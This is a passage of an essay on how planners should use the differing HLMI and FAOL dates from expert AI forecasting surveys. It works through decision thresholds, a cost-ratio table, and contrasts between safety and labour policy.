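Someone who wants respondents to think before they answer might prefer FAOL, because people had already estimated when five particular jobs would be automated before they reached that question. Forecasters often do better when they break a vague question into concrete parts. But these parts all drew attention to work that machines can't yet do, and nobody asked respondents to list recent surprises in what machines can do. The FAOL group also wasn't told to assume that science continues undisrupted, so its date is a poor choice for anyone whose plan makes that assumption.

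The pooled forecast is meant to spare writers from choosing between two dates, but it has become a third date to choose from, as Grilo's post shows. It is also hard to explain. One reader of the forum discussion couldn't follow the description that Adamczewski recommends and had to look up what the "middle half" of experts meant. Writers who use the pooled forecast have to tell readers that it mixes answers to two questions, so they might as well give both answers.

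I think any article that quotes one date should also give the other, which takes only one sentence. In a newspaper article on the latest survey, Portfolio leads with 2042 for HLMI, then gives 2098 for occupations and warns that the result depends on the question. The warning matters as much as the second date, because without it readers may take the gap for the time that adoption needs, as RAND did. Two dates still leave a planner without an answer, though. Portfolio observes that the expected date determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems, and its two dates give them either 18 or 74 years from the time of the survey.

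Anyone with a decision to make should start with that decision and ask which event would make the present arrangements fail, and how likely that event has to be before acting is worthwhile. Two people who follow this rule can use different dates without either being wrong. They can also use it to justify cherry-picking, since almost any date will match some milestone at some probability. To prevent that, planners should write down the milestone and the probability before they look at the dates.

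ESPAI may not include the milestone policymakers need. RAND points out that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity or biology long before it is generally intelligent under any definition. If so, policymakers would be wrong to wait for machines that can do every task, whenever those are expected. ESPAI's narrower questions, such as when AI could find and patch a security flaw, may be more useful for such decisions. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to do that well before HLMI.

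### A planner who acts at 20%

Suppose a government agency can't improvise its preparations once the machines exist, so it has to choose in advance the year by which it will be ready. Let C be the cost of being ready when the milestone hasn't arrived, L the loss from being unready when it has, and P(t) the chance that it has arrived by year *t*. Being ready by then is worthwhile if

P(t) × L > [1 − P(t)] × C

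which is the same as

P(t) > C / (C + L)

A planner who acts once the chance reaches 20% therefore treats acting too late as four times as bad as acting too early. The table gives the dates for this and other ratios. The HLMI and FAOL columns come from the original analysis of the 2023 survey. The last column comes from Adamczewski's pool, and he gives no 10% date for it.

| Cost of being late ÷ cost of being early | Act at | HLMI | FAOL | Pooled median |
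|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 2027 | 2037 | – |
| 4 | 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 2048 |
| 1 | 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 2073 |
| ¼ | 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 2103 |

The contradiction matters less to planners who worry more about being late, because they plan around lower probability thresholds, where the dates are closer together. The two milestones are 10 years apart at a threshold of 10%, 20 years at 20%, and 69 years at 50%. Relative to how far away the dates are, the gap is almost as large at the lower thresholds, but budgets and laws are planned in years, so the absolute gap matters more.

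At 20%, the pool is not much of a compromise, because taking the median puts it only three years before the FAOL date. A planner who chose it to stay neutral would in effect be using the FAOL date.

The gap is still twenty years, and it matters more if preparation is slow. An agency that needs eight years to train inspectors and pass a law would have had to start in 2023 to be ready by the HLMI date, but could wait until 2043 to be ready by the FAOL date. These dates are also three years old. The 50% dates were earlier in the December 2024 survey, and if each whole curve moved in proportion, the 20% dates are now about 2030 for HLMI and 2046 for FAOL.

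Sometimes she doesn't have to decide which question to believe. Suppose she can be ready in 2031 or in 2051. Waiting saves 20 years of upkeep but leaves her exposed if the milestone arrives in between. The HLMI forecast rises from 20% to about 52% over those years, so it gives her a 32% chance of being caught out. The FAOL forecast rises from roughly 6% to 20%, a chance of about 14%. If we ignore interest and assume that she pays the upkeep for the whole period, being ready early is the cheaper choice when the loss from being caught out exceeds

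- 20 / 0.32 ≈ 63 years of upkeep, on the HLMI forecast
- 20 / 0.14 ≈ 143 years of upkeep, on the FAOL forecast

Whichever forecast is right, she should be ready in 2031 if she puts the loss at 500 years of upkeep, and she should wait if she puts it at 30. The wording of the question changes her decision only if she puts the loss between 63 and 143 years. The exact limits depend on my assumptions about the curves, but any pair of forecasts will have a middle range like this, and many real decisions will fall outside it.

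### Safety policy and labour policy

A safety agency will often be on the high side of that range. Monitoring AI companies or planning for an emergency costs little compared with a catastrophe, so a chance of 10% or less may justify either. RAND compares this with military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The relevant milestone is also early, because a dangerous system can do harm as soon as it exists, even if only its developer has it.

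In labour policy, the harms of acting too early and too late are more balanced. A government that acts too late leaves people unemployed for longer than necessary, but one that acts too early may steer them out of jobs that would have lasted another 30 years. A ministry might therefore not make large changes until the chance is near 50%, and the survey's two dates for a 50% chance are 69 years apart. So the survey helps least with labour policy, which FAOL seems to have been designed to inform.

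FAOL is a poor milestone for a labour ministry because it is the year when the last occupation becomes automatable, and most workers would feel the effects much earlier. In the 2023 results of Grace and colleagues, truck drivers and retail salespeople have an even chance of being automatable by around the mid-2030s, some 80 years before FAOL. Those dates still refer to what machines could do, so the ministry would have to add its own estimate of how quickly firms will use them. Past technologies have spread at very different speeds. According to RAND, American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

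RAND advises letting labour policy respond to observable effects, such as job losses and changes in productivity, rather than to a forecast date. It also suggests observable triggers for revising long timelines, including AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. This approach avoids having to choose between HLMI and FAOL, but the wording of the triggers can still be disputed. The second trigger counts research that AI has "substantially" automated, and by Anthropic's own ratings AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the company's work. Officials could argue for years about whether that is enough, as researchers have about tasks and occupations. And if a measure takes eight years to prepare, a trigger that depends on visible change may come too late, so the agency would still need a forecast.
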